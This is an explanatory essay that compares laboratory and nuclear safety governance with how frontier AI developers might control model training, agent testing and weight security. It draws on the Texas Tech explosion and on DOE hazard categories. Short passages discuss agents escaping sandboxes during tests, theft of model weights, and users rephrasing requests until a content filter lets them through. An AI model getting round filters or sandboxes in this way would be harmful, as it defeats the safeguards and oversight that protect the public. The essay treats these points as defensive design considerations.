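# Laboratory Safety Governance as a Model for Frontier AI Developers: Where It Fits and Where It Breaks

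## How laboratories manage hazards and why AI developers are compared with them

Laboratory safety governance is the set of rules, offices and working habits that research institutions use to try to do dangerous work without hurting people. In the United States, the most elaborate systems are at the Department of Energy's national laboratories, some of which handle plutonium and high explosives, and at research universities, where one chemistry building may hold thousands of hazardous substances in small bottles. People who worry about advanced AI often recommend that the companies building it run themselves the same way. Whether this advice is sound depends on whether the reasons laboratory safety works also apply to a company that sells software to the public.

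Safety specialists distinguish hazard from risk. A *hazard* is something able to cause harm, such as an explosive compound or an AI model able to break into computer systems. *Risk* combines how likely a hazard is to cause harm with how bad the harm would be. A gram of explosive is the same hazard in a locked steel box as in a student's hand, but the risk is much higher in the student's hand. A *control* is any measure that prevents or limits harm from a hazard, such as equipment, a rule, a review or a limit on quantity. Controls usually act only on hazards that somebody has thought of. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a paper on robots in laboratories, gives the example of software that keeps a robot within the safe limits its designers modelled but does nothing about a hazard they left out.

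### What a frontier AI developer does

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Axios' *The labs and the buzzwords behind AI's big bets* (2026) includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in its rundown of the industry.

The company first trains the model by running huge amounts of text, computer code and other material through a program on thousands of specialised chips. The program adjusts billions of numbers until it predicts the material well. Further rounds of training reward the model for useful answers and for finishing tasks. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model.

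Testing overlaps with training. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, give the model tasks to find out how capable it is and whether it can do dangerous things, such as attack a computer network or help someone make a weapon. In many of these tests the model works as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself by running commands and using other software. Meanwhile, the company's engineers may already be using the model to write code or help with research. Internal use means all of a developer's use of its own model, including testing and research, before a public release or without one.

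Companies release models in two main ways. A company can offer the model as an online service that customers send requests to. The weights stay on computers the company controls, so it can watch for abuse, change the model or cut off a customer. The company can instead release an open-weight model by publishing the weights, which anyone can then download and run, but it cannot recall those copies.

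Developers have also written rules for themselves. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, dates the first such policy to September 2023 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists twelve developers that have since published one. These policies typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic named its grades of safeguard "AI Safety Levels" after the laboratory biosafety levels described below.

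### How laboratories organise safety

The government owns most of the national laboratories, and a university or company runs each of them under contract. The contract is what binds the laboratory to the department's safety rules. Over the particular rules stands a general system, Integrated Safety Management (ISM), whose purpose is to build safety into the planning and doing of all work at the department's sites. The department first issued a policy of this kind in 1996. The Department of Energy's *Integrated Safety Management Policy* (2011), with minor changes made in 2018, sets out five core functions. Suppose that a chemist wants to make a new compound that may be explosive:

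1. *Define the scope of work.* Managers translate the laboratory's mission into tasks, set expectations, rank the tasks and allocate resources. The chemist writes down what she will make, how much of it and for what purpose.
2. *Analyze the hazards.* She and her colleagues identify, analyse and categorise what could do harm: here, detonation by heat, friction or a spark.
3. *Develop and implement hazard controls.* They agree which standards apply, choose controls and fix the "safety envelope", the limits inside which the work must stay. For the compound this might mean a maximum batch size, a blast shield and tongs in place of fingers.
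4. *Perform work within controls.* They confirm that everything is ready, and only then make the compound.
5. *Provide feedback and continuous improvement.* They gather information on whether the controls were adequate. If the compound proved touchier than expected, the next batch is smaller.

The functions form a continuous cycle. The Department of Energy's *A Basic Overview of Integrated Safety Management* (2022) explains that sites match the rigour of their approach to the complexity and inherent risk of the planned work, so repainting a corridor and machining plutonium go through the same five steps with very different amounts of analysis. The feedback step also extends to other sites. The Department of Energy's *DOE Corporate Operating Experience Program* (2026), an order approved in August, requires a contractor to enter a lesson in a shared database when it is relevant to other sites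 and could help them avoid an incident, work better or save money.

Seven guiding principles accompany the functions in the Department of Energy policy:

- *Line management responsibility for safety.* The managers who direct the work are directly responsible for protecting workers, the public and the environment.
- *Clear roles and responsibilities.* Lines of authority for safety are unambiguous at every level of the department and its contractors.
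- *Competence commensurate with responsibilities.* People have the experience, knowledge and skills that their duties require.
- *Balanced priorities.* Managers divide resources among safety, the research programme and operations, and protecting people and the environment is a priority whenever they plan or carry out work.
- *Identification of safety standards and requirements.* Before work starts, the people responsible evaluate its hazards and agree on standards which, properly implemented, give adequate assurance of protection.
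- *Hazard controls tailored to work being performed.* Physical safeguards and working rules fit the particular task and its hazards.
- *Operations authorization.* The parties agree in advance on the conditions an operation must satisfy to start and to continue.

Under line management responsibility, the manager who wants an experimental result is responsible for getting it safely, even though the laboratory also employs safety specialists. Newcomers misread this principle more often than any other. Banks put more emphasis on separating roles, using a three lines model that adds one group of staff to oversee risk and another to audit everyone.

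The policy also expects something harder to write down, a "safety culture" in which managers and workers hold safe work as a core value and employees feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies research on industrial disasters to AI, opens its discussion of safety culture by warning against treating culture as a component that an organisation can install to solve a problem. A company could quickly adopt the text of the ISM policy without acquiring the culture it describes.

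ISM is under some pressure within the Department of Energy. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports that the department had revised or cancelled about 58 directives by 13 August 2026, 34 of them in that laboratory's own contract. The core of ISM survived. The August order on operating experience still refers to ISM's functions and principles, and Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, which lists the directives that bind the particle-physics laboratory near Chicago, still includes the order on Integrated Safety Management after the changes of 18 August. It no longer includes an order listed in the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's February register of department standards as "Differing Professional Opinions for Technical Issues" of environment, safety and health (DNFSB (2026)). The order on employee concerns remains, so Fermilab's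 staff still have a channel for complaints, but that contract no longer includes the one meant for technical disagreement.

Universities manage hazards more loosely. A principal investigator, usually a professor, leads a research group, raises its money, chooses its experiments and is responsible for safety in its laboratories. A central safety office trains people, inspects laboratories, disposes of waste and gives advice. Committees review certain kinds of research before it begins. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) names two of them as the present enforcers of moral limits on research: institutional review boards, which examine studies on human subjects, and institutional animal care and use committees. Other committees cover genetically modified organisms and radioactive material. Much chemistry needs no committee's approval, however, so its safety depends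 mostly on the professor's judgement. Texas Tech University relied too heavily on that judgement before a 2010 explosion maimed a graduate student.

Laboratories that work with microbes use four biosafety levels (BSL), each a set of practices and containment measures matched to the danger of the organism and the work. The US manual that describes the levels is advisory, but many agencies base their rules on it.

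| Level | Typical organisms |
|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to cause disease in healthy adults |
| BSL-2 | Moderate danger; cause disease of varying severity, but not chiefly by spreading through the air |
| BSL-3 | Can spread through the air and cause potentially lethal infection |
| BSL-4 | High danger of life-threatening disease through the air, with no known treatment |

Biologists choose the level based on the organism, how easily it infects, how it passes from person to person, where the sample came from and what they intend to do with it, since procedures that produce a fine spray are more dangerous. When data are lacking, the manual advises using stricter safeguards than may prove necessary.

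### Why people make the comparison

The most important similarity between laboratories and AI developers is that both do research whose results nobody knows beforehand. A chemist making a new compound cannot be sure how it will behave, and a developer training a larger model cannot be sure what it will be able to do.

Both also employ experts who are proud of their skill, short of time and inclined to resent procedure. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), the press release for the August changes, reflects this attitude. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "removing unnecessary barriers" so that scientists could concentrate on their missions, and the department had worked with laboratory leaders to choose which rules to change. A press release in favour of cutting rules is weak evidence of how scientists behave at the bench, but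 it does show that impatience with paperwork reaches the top of institutions with decades of practice in safety. There is little reason to expect more patience from software engineers.

AI companies call themselves labs, and so do most people who write about them. In *You don't have to tell them “labs”*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) grants that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each began as a real laboratory and still have laboratories inside them. But he thinks the word gives ordinary companies an air of purity, and that a firm that hires "Growth Account Executives" is a company. *Stop calling them labs*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, likewise argues that laboratories do not sell products to hundreds of millions of users or hire lobbyists in bulk. Some commenters replied that a major part of what these firms do is scientific experimentation, as one expects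 of a laboratory. A more helpful exchange in the comments draws a comparison with drug companies. A drug company may have a high-containment laboratory staffed by laboratory workers, yet everybody calls the firm a pharmaceutical company. Laboratory controls apply to the rooms where the dangerous work happens, whatever else the firm does.

Many works now compare AI with older dangerous technologies. Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and sorts them into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last comes close to addressing how a single company should run its work. Research in that area is relatively recent and tends to be optimistic. One proposal Hatz describes would have developers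 show, as nuclear operators do, that their activities keep certain risks below preset thresholds.

Critics of such proposals say that the two fields are too different because AI is general-purpose software that is hard to detect, private companies lead its development, it changes fast, and experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but denies that they make the comparison worthless. In her reading, writers borrow nuclear concepts to describe strategic rivalry, learn from nuclear failures, and cite the bolder nuclear schemes to make ambitious ideas respectable. She notes that these uses do not require the close similarity that direct policy transfer would. Her review covers works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, so it shows how people use the analogy but cannot show whether a borrowed measure would work. Telling an AI developer to adopt a laboratory's controls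 is direct transfer, so the similarity between laboratories and AI developers has to be checked.

### The transfer test

The check can take the form of a short argument, with K standing for some fact about laboratories:

1. A control works in laboratories because condition K holds there.
2. K holds, or does not hold, at an AI developer.
3. So the control carries over, fails or must change.

K is a *transfer condition*, a fact about laboratories that the control depends on and that must also be true of the developer for the control to work there. Most controls have several transfer conditions, and if any one of them fails, the control either cannot carry over or must be redesigned.

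A fume hood, found in nearly every chemistry laboratory, is a ventilated cabinet with a sliding glass front. A fan pulls air from the room through the opening, across the flasks and out through a duct, often to the roof, so that vapour moves away from the chemist's face. This works because vapour leaves the flask at a known place, goes where the moving air takes it, and weakens as it mixes with the air outside. The same method would fail for an AI model able to break into computer systems. A copy of the model's weights, a string of commands sent to somebody else's machine, or an answer containing harmful instructions might escape. These travel over network connections, and they don't weaken as they spread, because the thousandth copy of a file works as well as the first.

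AI developers have no use for a fume hood itself, but they share its purpose, which is to let people work on a hazard with a barrier in between. They pursue that purpose with a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose connections to the outside they cut or filter. A sandbox has its own transfer condition, which is that its builders know every way out and have guarded it, and that condition needs checking separately.

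Even inside the laboratory, a fume hood can clear the fumes from a dangerous synthesis but cannot stop the chemist from publishing the recipe. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* makes the same point about automated biology, where protocols can do damage even if no robot carries them out: "A physical interlock cannot prevent harmful information release". Physical controls therefore protect against some laboratory hazards, such as fumes, but not the release of dangerous information.

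Conditions can also lapse over time. According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, much of the work in dangerous science depends on tacit knowledge, the unwritten, hands-on skill that people seldom acquire outside professionally managed laboratories. This is a safeguard against misuse, though nobody designed it. AI systems connected to automated laboratories may let untrusted people do without that skill, which would weaken the safeguard for biology itself as well as for anyone who hoped to copy it.

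A difference between two fields matters only if some control depends on it. Model weights have no mass, so controls that work by weighing material cannot be applied to them. The principle that the manager who orders the work is responsible for its safety still applies, since software companies have managers too. Similarities also matter only if some control depends on them. No control depends on a workplace being called a laboratory, so the dispute over the name has no bearing on safety.

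People who doubt the laboratory model often cite four differences between laboratories and AI developers. Laboratories can measure and contain their hazards, their accidents mostly cause immediate harm to people nearby, chemicals do not act on their own, and national laboratories are not racing rivals to market. Each difference is partly true, but it counts against the model only to the extent that a particular control relies on that laboratory condition.

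## Where the laboratory model fits: experiments whose outcome is unknown

The laboratory model fits AI developers best where their work is new. An oil refinery makes a limited range of products within operating limits that engineers worked out long ago, and a power reactor does much the same thing every day. Their operators can list most of what might go wrong and write a procedure for each case. In a research laboratory, the work keeps changing. Two students under the same professor may face quite different hazards, and either may face a new one next month.

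American regulators faced this problem in the 1980s, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) controlled dangerous chemicals mainly by setting exposure limits for individual substances. That suited factories, where workers handled large quantities in repetitive processes, but laboratory workers used a wider variety of chemicals in smaller amounts and often changed their procedures. In 1990 OSHA therefore issued a separate Laboratory Standard, which requires each employer to write its own working practices into a "chemical hygiene plan".

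Frontier AI developers are in the same position as laboratories because their staff change the model, its training and the software it can use from month to month. A list of forbidden abilities would always be out of date, but a procedure for examining new work before it starts can catch hazards that were unknown when the procedure was written. ISM's five functions are such a procedure because they aren't tied to particular hazards. The comparison holds for training and testing, but running a finished model for customers every day is closer to running the refinery.

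### The Texas Tech explosion

In October 2008 Texas Tech University joined a research programme on detecting explosives. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the programme, and Northeastern University held the main agreement. Texas Tech's chemists made new compounds that might explode and measured their properties. The agreements required committees to approve research on human subjects, animals or recombinant DNA before it began, but required no such approval for making explosives.

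On 7 January 2010 one of these compounds detonated in a graduate student's mortar. The following account comes from *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, published in October 2011 by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines.

The student was in his fifth year and had worked with explosives for about a year. He had no formal training in handling them, so he had prepared by reading the literature. The two principal investigators had set a limit of 100 milligrams on how much compound a student could make. They told some students about it in conversation and assumed that senior students would tell the newer ones. None of the students interviewed in the investigation knew of a strict limit. They thought they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams.

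About a month before the accident, he and a first-year student he was mentoring began making a derivative of nickel hydrazine perchlorate in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. They had to heat some samples and drop a hammer on others, and each hammer drop used 15 to 20 milligrams. Several small batches would have supplied enough, but the students worried that the batches would differ, so they decided to make a single batch of about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit they had not heard of. They never weighed the product, so the exact amount is unknown. They did not consult the principal investigators, and no written rule of the laboratory, the department or the university required them to.

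The students had found that small amounts did not ignite or explode on impact when wet with water or hexane, a solvent. They assumed the same precaution would work for 10 grams, and nobody carried out a formal hazard evaluation. The senior student saw clumps in the product, put about half of it in a mortar with some hexane and gently broke up the clumps with a pestle. He took off his goggles and walked away, then came back without them to stir the compound "one more time", and it exploded. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face and injured an eye.

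The same research groups had two warnings about three years earlier. In one, a reaction gave off nitrogen with loud bangs, and the frightened student ran. The group concluded that a student should stay to inform the emergency responders. In the other, a student mixed up units and made 30 grams of a known explosive, three times as much as the batch that later exploded. A principal investigator found out only by asking at a group meeting how much the student had made, and at once divided the material into safer portions. The student who later lost his fingers was at that meeting. Nobody reported the mistake outside the research groups, and some of their members first heard of the two incidents after the 2010 explosion.

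The university's safety office inspected the chemistry laboratories and often found violations. It reported them to the professor and the head of department, who often did nothing. The office had no authority to close a laboratory, and it answered to the vice president for administration and finance, who had no direct authority over professors. Some professors thought the violation notices were "building a case" against them. Homeland Security could have ended the funding, but it had set no safety terms for the explosives work beyond a general clause making the university responsible for its researchers.

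After the accident, all the universities in the programme voluntarily stopped their work on explosives. They agreed not to resume until they had made safety changes and an independent board of explosives experts had audited their written procedures. The stoppage lasted about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months at the partner universities.

### The same failures at an AI developer

Each failure at Texas Tech has a counterpart in an AI developer's ordinary decisions. The developer examples in the table are hypothetical, but in several incidents in 2026, agents being tested caused harm outside the developers' own systems.

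| At Texas Tech | At an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Supervisors passed on a 100 mg limit by word of mouth | A manager mentions a cap on the number of agents in a test, and nobody enters it in the settings that launch the test |
| Students scaled up to about 10 g without asking | Engineers start a much larger training run, or give an agent internet access, as a routine technical choice |
| Students relied on what they had seen in small samples | A team relies on safety tests of a smaller model, or of the same model before it had the new tool |
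| Each student decided when to wear goggles | Each tester decides whether to keep monitoring on during a test with the safeguards removed |
| The group dealt with the 30 g mistake and told nobody outside | Engineers block an agent's unexpected connection to an outside computer and carry on |
| The safety office could advise but could not close a laboratory | Safety staff can comment on a training run but cannot stop it |
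| The funder set no safety terms for explosives | Investors and large customers never ask how the company tests its models |

Scale is the most instructive of these comparisons. The students used the same compound and the same precaution against an explosion in the small batches and the large one, and the increase in quantity alone was enough to turn a manageable hazard into a maiming one. After the accident, the programme's review board recommended a maximum of 500 milligrams, roughly a tenth of what the student's mortar held. The limit followed Navy guidelines on the amount that can injure a person without doing permanent harm.

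An AI developer can scale up in more ways than a chemist can. It can use more computing power in training, run more copies of a model at once, let them work longer, connect them to more tools, or remove safeguards to test what the model can do without them. Each of these changes can raise the risk even if the experiment keeps the same name. Tools need particular care because they can turn a model's knowledge into action. If a model can only describe how to break into a computer, a person has to carry out the break-in, but with a network connection the model may do it by itself.

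The comparison is weaker on the remedy. Texas Tech's principal investigators decided that 500 milligrams was too risky and set their own limit at 50, half their previous limit. They could do so because small samples were enough for much of what they wanted to learn. The instructions for their two heating tests called for only 2 and 10 milligrams. A developer that wants to know what a large model can do eventually has to train it, since tests on a small model may miss abilities that appear only with size. Developers can therefore accept a cap on copies, hours or tools more easily than a cap on the model's size.

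### One AI job through the five functions

Suppose a developer has just trained a larger model and wants to know how well it can break into computer systems. The team plans to disable the model's trained refusal to do this, then run fifty copies as agents against a set of practice machines for two days.

Under the first function, *define the scope of work*, the team writes down which version of the model it will test, how many copies it will run, for how long, with which tools and for what purpose. The AI team can do this at least as well as the chemist, because software can block more copies than planned from starting, whereas nothing stops a chemist from adding more powder to a flask than planned. But the team cannot write down what the agents will do, because the test is to let them find their own way in.

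The AI version is weakest at the next function, *analyze the hazards*. The team can list some dangers: an agent might attack a machine outside the exercise, a copy of the weights might leave the building, or somebody might steal the attack methods that the agents discover. It can also study results from the previous model. A chemist who suspects that a compound explodes easily can go further by making a few milligrams, dropping a hammer on them and comparing the result with known explosives before she makes more. The AI team's closest equivalent is the test it is planning. It can start with one copy for one hour and no outside connection, and study the results before adding anything. But it has no accepted way to calculate how bad the full test could be, and no counterpart to the Navy's figure that links a quantity to an injury.

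For the third function, *develop and implement hazard controls*, the team has many options. CSB explains that safety specialists rank controls by reliability and put those that need a person to act every time near the bottom. Goggles come last because somebody has to decide to wear them. By the same ranking, a sandbox with no physical connection to the internet is more reliable than an instruction telling the agents to leave other companies' computers alone, which works only if every agent follows it every time. ISM also expects the parties to agree on the standards that apply, and here the AI team has little to draw on beyond its own company's policy. University chemists faced a similar problem. In 2011 the chemical industry could consult a 550-page book setting out twelve methods of hazard evaluation, but CSB found no comprehensive guidance for research laboratories and asked the American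 Chemical Society to write some.

Before it can *perform work within controls*, the team must confirm that it is ready. Someone who did not build the sandbox should try to get out of it, and the person on duty should practise shutting everything down. Battelle, which helps run several national laboratories, has a rule in its booklet *The Safe Conduct of Research* that staff never carry out a first-time operation without thoroughly discussing what could go wrong. For this test, the team would decide in advance whom to call if an agent reached another company's network. The unsolved problem is that the team relies on a computer system to confine a model while testing how well that model defeats computer systems.

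The AI team has an advantage in the last function, *provide feedback and continuous improvement*. At Texas Tech, investigators had to reconstruct events mainly from interviews because the students had not dated their notebooks or always recorded the quantities they used. A developer's software can log every command an agent issues. Someone still has to read the log and recognise near misses, which is hard because an agent's failed attempt to make a forbidden connection doesn't draw attention the way an explosion does. The team should decide beforehand to record every such attempt, successful or not.

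### Whether laboratories deserve copying

One objection is that Texas Tech is a poor example of laboratory safety. CSB found weaknesses at every layer of the university's safety management and further gaps outside it. It had also collected preliminary information on 120 other incidents in university laboratories since 2001. In the press release for the report, CSB (2011), investigator Cheryl MacKenzie said that, compared with industry, laboratory safety "is unregulated and lacks good practice guidance".

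The federal Laboratory Standard would hardly have helped. OSHA wrote it to protect people from chemicals that harm them through exposure, such as carcinogens. It covered explosives and flammable liquids only in its training rules and did not require anyone to evaluate such physical hazards. The standard did not bind Texas Tech, because Texas had not extended workplace safety regulation to public employees. The university still chose to model its 1997 chemical hygiene plan on the standard, so the plan required written procedures for carcinogens but not for explosives. Texas Tech had copied a control whose transfer condition failed there, because exposure was not the main danger. An AI developer could make the same mistake by borrowing a laboratory rule without asking what the rule was for.

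The objection counts more against universities than against the controls, most of which Texas Tech lacked. The Department of Energy's explosives manual already required contractors who wanted an exemption from a mandatory safety rule to request it in writing, have an experienced engineer review the request, and plan for any new danger. Nobody can prove that such a procedure would have saved the student's fingers, but someone who understood the danger of 10 grams would at least have reviewed the amount.

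It is harder to tell whether laboratories get safer when they adopt these controls. Texas Tech's safety director now reports to the vice president for research, who controls internal research money. In June 2015, according to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, the agency closed its recommendation that Texas Tech revise its safety plan because the new plan covered physical hazards and the related training. Closing the recommendation did not require a fall in injuries. In a 2020 discussion on the website of the American Chemical Society's safety division, DCHAS (2020), the Texas Tech chemist Dominick Casadonte said that the university withheld pay from staff who did not complete a safety exam, and that compliance had reached 100 per cent. Asked whether graduate students had noticed a difference, he said that things "feel" different but that nobody had formally tracked it.

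Progress on incident reporting has been slow. In 2011 CSB asked Texas Tech to set up a system for reporting incidents and near misses. Texas Tech University's *2025 Annual Report for the Department of Environmental Health & Safety* (2025) says that an online system for tracking all campus incidents and injuries was fully implemented that year, and that 84 per cent of corrective actions were closed. In a memorandum for the autumn term, Texas Tech University (2026) still promised to identify and escalate concerns "more quickly and consistently".

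Other universities did not necessarily learn from the case. In 2016 a tank of hydrogen and oxygen exploded at the University of Hawaii and badly injured a researcher, Thea Ekins-Coward. Fukuoka and Furusho (2022), in *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories*, compared the two accident reports and found many of the same failures, including missing written procedures, a near miss that nobody analysed and funders that did not ask for a risk analysis. In Hawaii, the warning sign was a cracking sound that the researcher noticed in similar equipment the day before the explosion. Chemistry World reported a claim that the laboratory had already run essentially the same experiment 10 or 11 times. Similarly, ten tests in which an AI team's agents behaved well provide little assurance that the agents are safe.

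The broader evidence on laboratory safety is poor. *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) found "no evidence of sweeping, fundamental changes" in the decade after a fire killed a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, which many had expected to be a turning point. No one had collected comprehensive figures on accidents in academic laboratories, and in the surveys reviewed, 25 to 38 per cent of laboratory workers had had an accident or injury that they did not report to their supervisor. In one survey, 18 per cent of academic researchers assessed risks before working, compared with 36 per cent in government and 43 per cent in industry. The industry figure, the most relevant to AI developers because they are companies, is still less than half.

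*From Survey to Action* (2026) surveyed 245 laboratory workers at one large American university. Of these, 85 per cent said their laboratory used written procedures, but only 68 per cent said it documented near misses. Although 52 per cent rated their laboratory's work as moderate or high risk, 96 per cent called the laboratory safe. Respondents were describing their own workplaces, so actual conditions may well be worse.

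National trends in laboratory accidents differ. In South Korea, Asia Business Daily reported 1,711 laboratory accidents between 2019 and August 2024, 59 per cent of them in universities, with 70 per cent more in 2023 than in 2019. Better reporting could explain some of that rise. The government evidently thought the problem real, because in April 2026 it announced penalties for the heads of institutions with repeated accidents, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Expands Safety Management Personnel and Strengthens Accountability*. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* shows that the rate of exposure incidents in Canadian laboratories handling dangerous microbes and toxins fell between 2016 and 2022, to 3.7 per 100 active licences. A rate can be calculated because these laboratories hold licences and report to a national surveillance programme,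 though a falling rate might also mean that people report less.

The case for laboratory controls therefore rests mostly on accident investigations. Investigators can show which control was missing when somebody got hurt, but not how many accidents that control prevents elsewhere.

### Controls that carry over

Despite that thin evidence, four controls suit AI developers, because each depends on conditions that a developer either meets already or can create.

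*Written limits* should apply to things that can be counted, such as computing power, copies, hours and permitted tools, and should appear where the people doing the work will see them. The developer should put each limit in the software that launches the job, so that nobody has to remember it from a conversation. The developer also needs a written procedure for requesting exceptions, or staff will work around the limits.

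*Fresh review when the scale or set-up changes* needs a trigger that does not depend on the judgement of the person making the change. Texas Tech's students could raise quantities by whatever they considered a "small" amount. Battelle describes a similar failure at a laboratory where, in 2013, pressure threw molten salt out of a reaction vessel and injured a researcher. Staff had operated the vessel open at the top for two years without managers noticing, left it idle for two more when the money ran out, and started it again without authorisation to run it open. An AI developer should review an old test afresh before reviving it with a new model. Research changes constantly, and reviewing every change would stop the work, so a sensible trigger is any change that goes beyond the written limits.

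*Recorded near misses* need workers who can report mistakes without being punished and someone outside the team to read the reports. CSB recommended giving one office the authority to make sure someone acts on each report. Developers can meet both conditions if their managers want to, and their automatic logs are a better starting point than a chemist's notebook.

*Stop-work* needs people who are entitled to halt a job and managers who back them. Battelle tells its staff that "anyone can stop work" and expects them to do so when they are unsure. Texas Tech's safety office had no such power before 2010. An AI company could give its engineers this power immediately, since stopping a test takes a few keystrokes. Restarting deserves as much thought as stopping, and the explosives programme set a good example by having outside experts check the procedures first. During a pause, explosives stay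 in a locked cupboard, but a model's weights remain a file on a computer that a thief could still copy.

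## Measuring and containing a hazard: materials compared with model weights

In the planned test of a model's hacking ability, the AI team could set limits and keep records but could not calculate how much harm the test might do. Operators of nuclear facilities can calculate this before anyone opens a container. Much of their safety system depends on that calculation, because a building whose contents could hurt people across the site needs stricter controls than one whose contents could hurt only the person at the bench.

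### How the Department of Energy grades a facility

The Department of Energy gives each nuclear facility a hazard category, based on how much radioactive material it holds and how far harm could reach. The rules in force are in *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018), with small corrections from January 2019. A separate edition for the department's Office of Nuclear Energy (2025) keeps the same categories and method.

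| Category | Where an accident could do significant harm | What usually puts a facility there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off the site | A large reactor, typically of 20 megawatts or more |
| 2 | On the site, beyond the immediate area | Enough material to give 1 rem to someone just under 300 metres away, or enough to risk an accidental chain reaction |
| 3 | Only the immediate area | Enough material to give 10 rem to someone 30 metres away |
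| Below 3 | No significant harm of these kinds | Smaller amounts |

A rem is a unit of radiation dose. One rem is about what an American receives from natural sources in three years.

The Category 3 threshold for plutonium-239, the kind used in weapons, is 38.2 grams, just under two cubic centimetres of the metal. The Category 2 threshold is 1,090 grams if the operator can show that a chain reaction is impossible. Otherwise, a separate limit on fissile material applies.

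Anyone can check the calculation behind these figures. For Category 2, the department assumes that a thousandth of a solid or powder escapes as particles small enough to breathe, which for 1,090 grams is 1.09 grams. It multiplies this by a dispersion factor of 0.0001 seconds per cubic metre, a measure of how much the air has thinned the cloud at that distance, and by a worker's breathing rate of about a third of a litre a second. The result is about 36 billionths of a gram inhaled, and that much plutonium-239 delivers a dose of about 1 rem.

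Most facilities hold several radioactive materials, so the operator divides the amount of each by its threshold and adds the results. For example, a laboratory might have 20 grams of plutonium-239 and half a gram of americium-241, which has a Category 3 threshold of 0.835 grams. Each amount is below its own threshold, but the fractions, 0.52 and 0.60, add up to more than 1, so the laboratory is in Category 3.

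The department's grading is also deliberately pessimistic. An operator whose stock varies must use the largest amount it will hold. Analysts must assume that no safeguards work during an accident, so a facility cannot get a lower category by installing good filters. They may adjust for the form of the material, since a solid block releases less than a fine powder. They consider what people might do wrong only where the motive is "short of intent to cause harm", and protection against theft is handled separately.

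### The release formula

Once a facility has a category, its analysts work out what particular accidents would release. They use a formula from the Department of Energy's *Airborne Release Fractions/Rates and Respirable Fractions for Nonreactor Nuclear Facilities* (1994), a handbook that the department reaffirmed in 2013:

**Release = material at risk × damage ratio × airborne release fraction × respirable fraction × leak path factor**

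- *Material at risk* is the amount that the accident could affect.
- *Damage ratio* is the fraction of that material that the accident does affect.
- *Airborne release fraction* is the part of the affected material that gets into the air.
- *Respirable fraction* is the part of the airborne material in particles small enough to reach the lungs.
- *Leak path factor* is the part of this that gets past walls, filters and other barriers.

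Suppose a worker knocks a can containing 1,000 grams of plutonium oxide powder off a bench and all of it spills, so the damage ratio is 1. For powder falling less than three metres, the handbook assigns an airborne release fraction of 0.002 and a respirable fraction of 0.3. If the building lets a tenth of the fine dust escape, the release is 1,000 × 1 × 0.002 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06 grams. Without the building it would be 0.6 grams, the figure that would matter for the hazard category.

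The two fractions come from experiments in 1981 at Pacific Northwest Laboratory, where Sutter, Johnston and Mishima spilled powders and liquids in still air and measured how much became airborne and the sizes of the airborne particles. One of the powders was depleted uranium oxide, which is nearly as dense as plutonium oxide. According to the handbook's section on *Free-Fall Spill Experiments*, they spilled between 25 and 1,000 grams of powder, so the can in the example is at the top of the tested range.

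The measurements are rough. The Department of Energy's *Free-Fall Spill of Powder Model* reports that results varied by a factor of ten or more where only a hundred-thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the powder became airborne. To allow for this, the handbook gives deliberately high values, which the Department of Energy (2019) calls bounding values. Even if the estimates are poor, the accident cannot release more than the kilogram in the can, because none of the four fractions can exceed 1.

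### Three conditions, tested on model weights

The formula and the categories work because material is conserved, barriers hold back a fraction of it, and removing some of it lowers the hazard. They would transfer to model weights only if these conditions also held there, and weights meet none of them fully.

When someone steals a hazardous material such as plutonium, it is no longer in the vault, so a careful inventory will eventually reveal the loss. A thief who copies a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so the developer's inventory would show nothing wrong. To discover the theft, the developer would have to notice the copying itself in its records of who opened the file and what left the network.

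Counting copies of a model also does not measure the hazard the way weighing a material does. A developer may run a model on thousands of machines to serve customers, but someone who steals one copy gets the same abilities as someone who steals a thousand. The number of running copies does matter in a test, because more agents can do more work, as the earlier example of the fifty agents showed.

*Barriers hold back a fraction of the material.* A filter that catches 90 per cent of the dust cuts the dose to a tenth. A security system that stops nine thieves out of ten makes theft less likely, but a thief who gets through can still take the whole model. The probability of theft could replace the leak path factor in the formula, but nobody could measure it by dropping cans in a laboratory, because attackers study the barrier and change their methods, whereas powder behaves the same way in every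 spill.

The size of the file does help the defender. Part of a model's weights is usually of little use, so a thief needs the complete file, which is enormous for a large model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limiting the rate at which data can leave the computers that hold the company's model weights. This is the closest thing AI developers have to a heavy door. If a file were one terabyte and the limit were ten megabits a second, a thief would need about nine days to get it out, and the developer would have that long to notice.

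Barriers around a model's answers seem to fit the formula better. A filter might block 95 per cent of requests for help with a weapon, but a user who fails can rephrase the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, about 64 per cent of users who tried twenty times would succeed at least once. A developer therefore also has to limit the number of attempts, for instance by suspending accounts.

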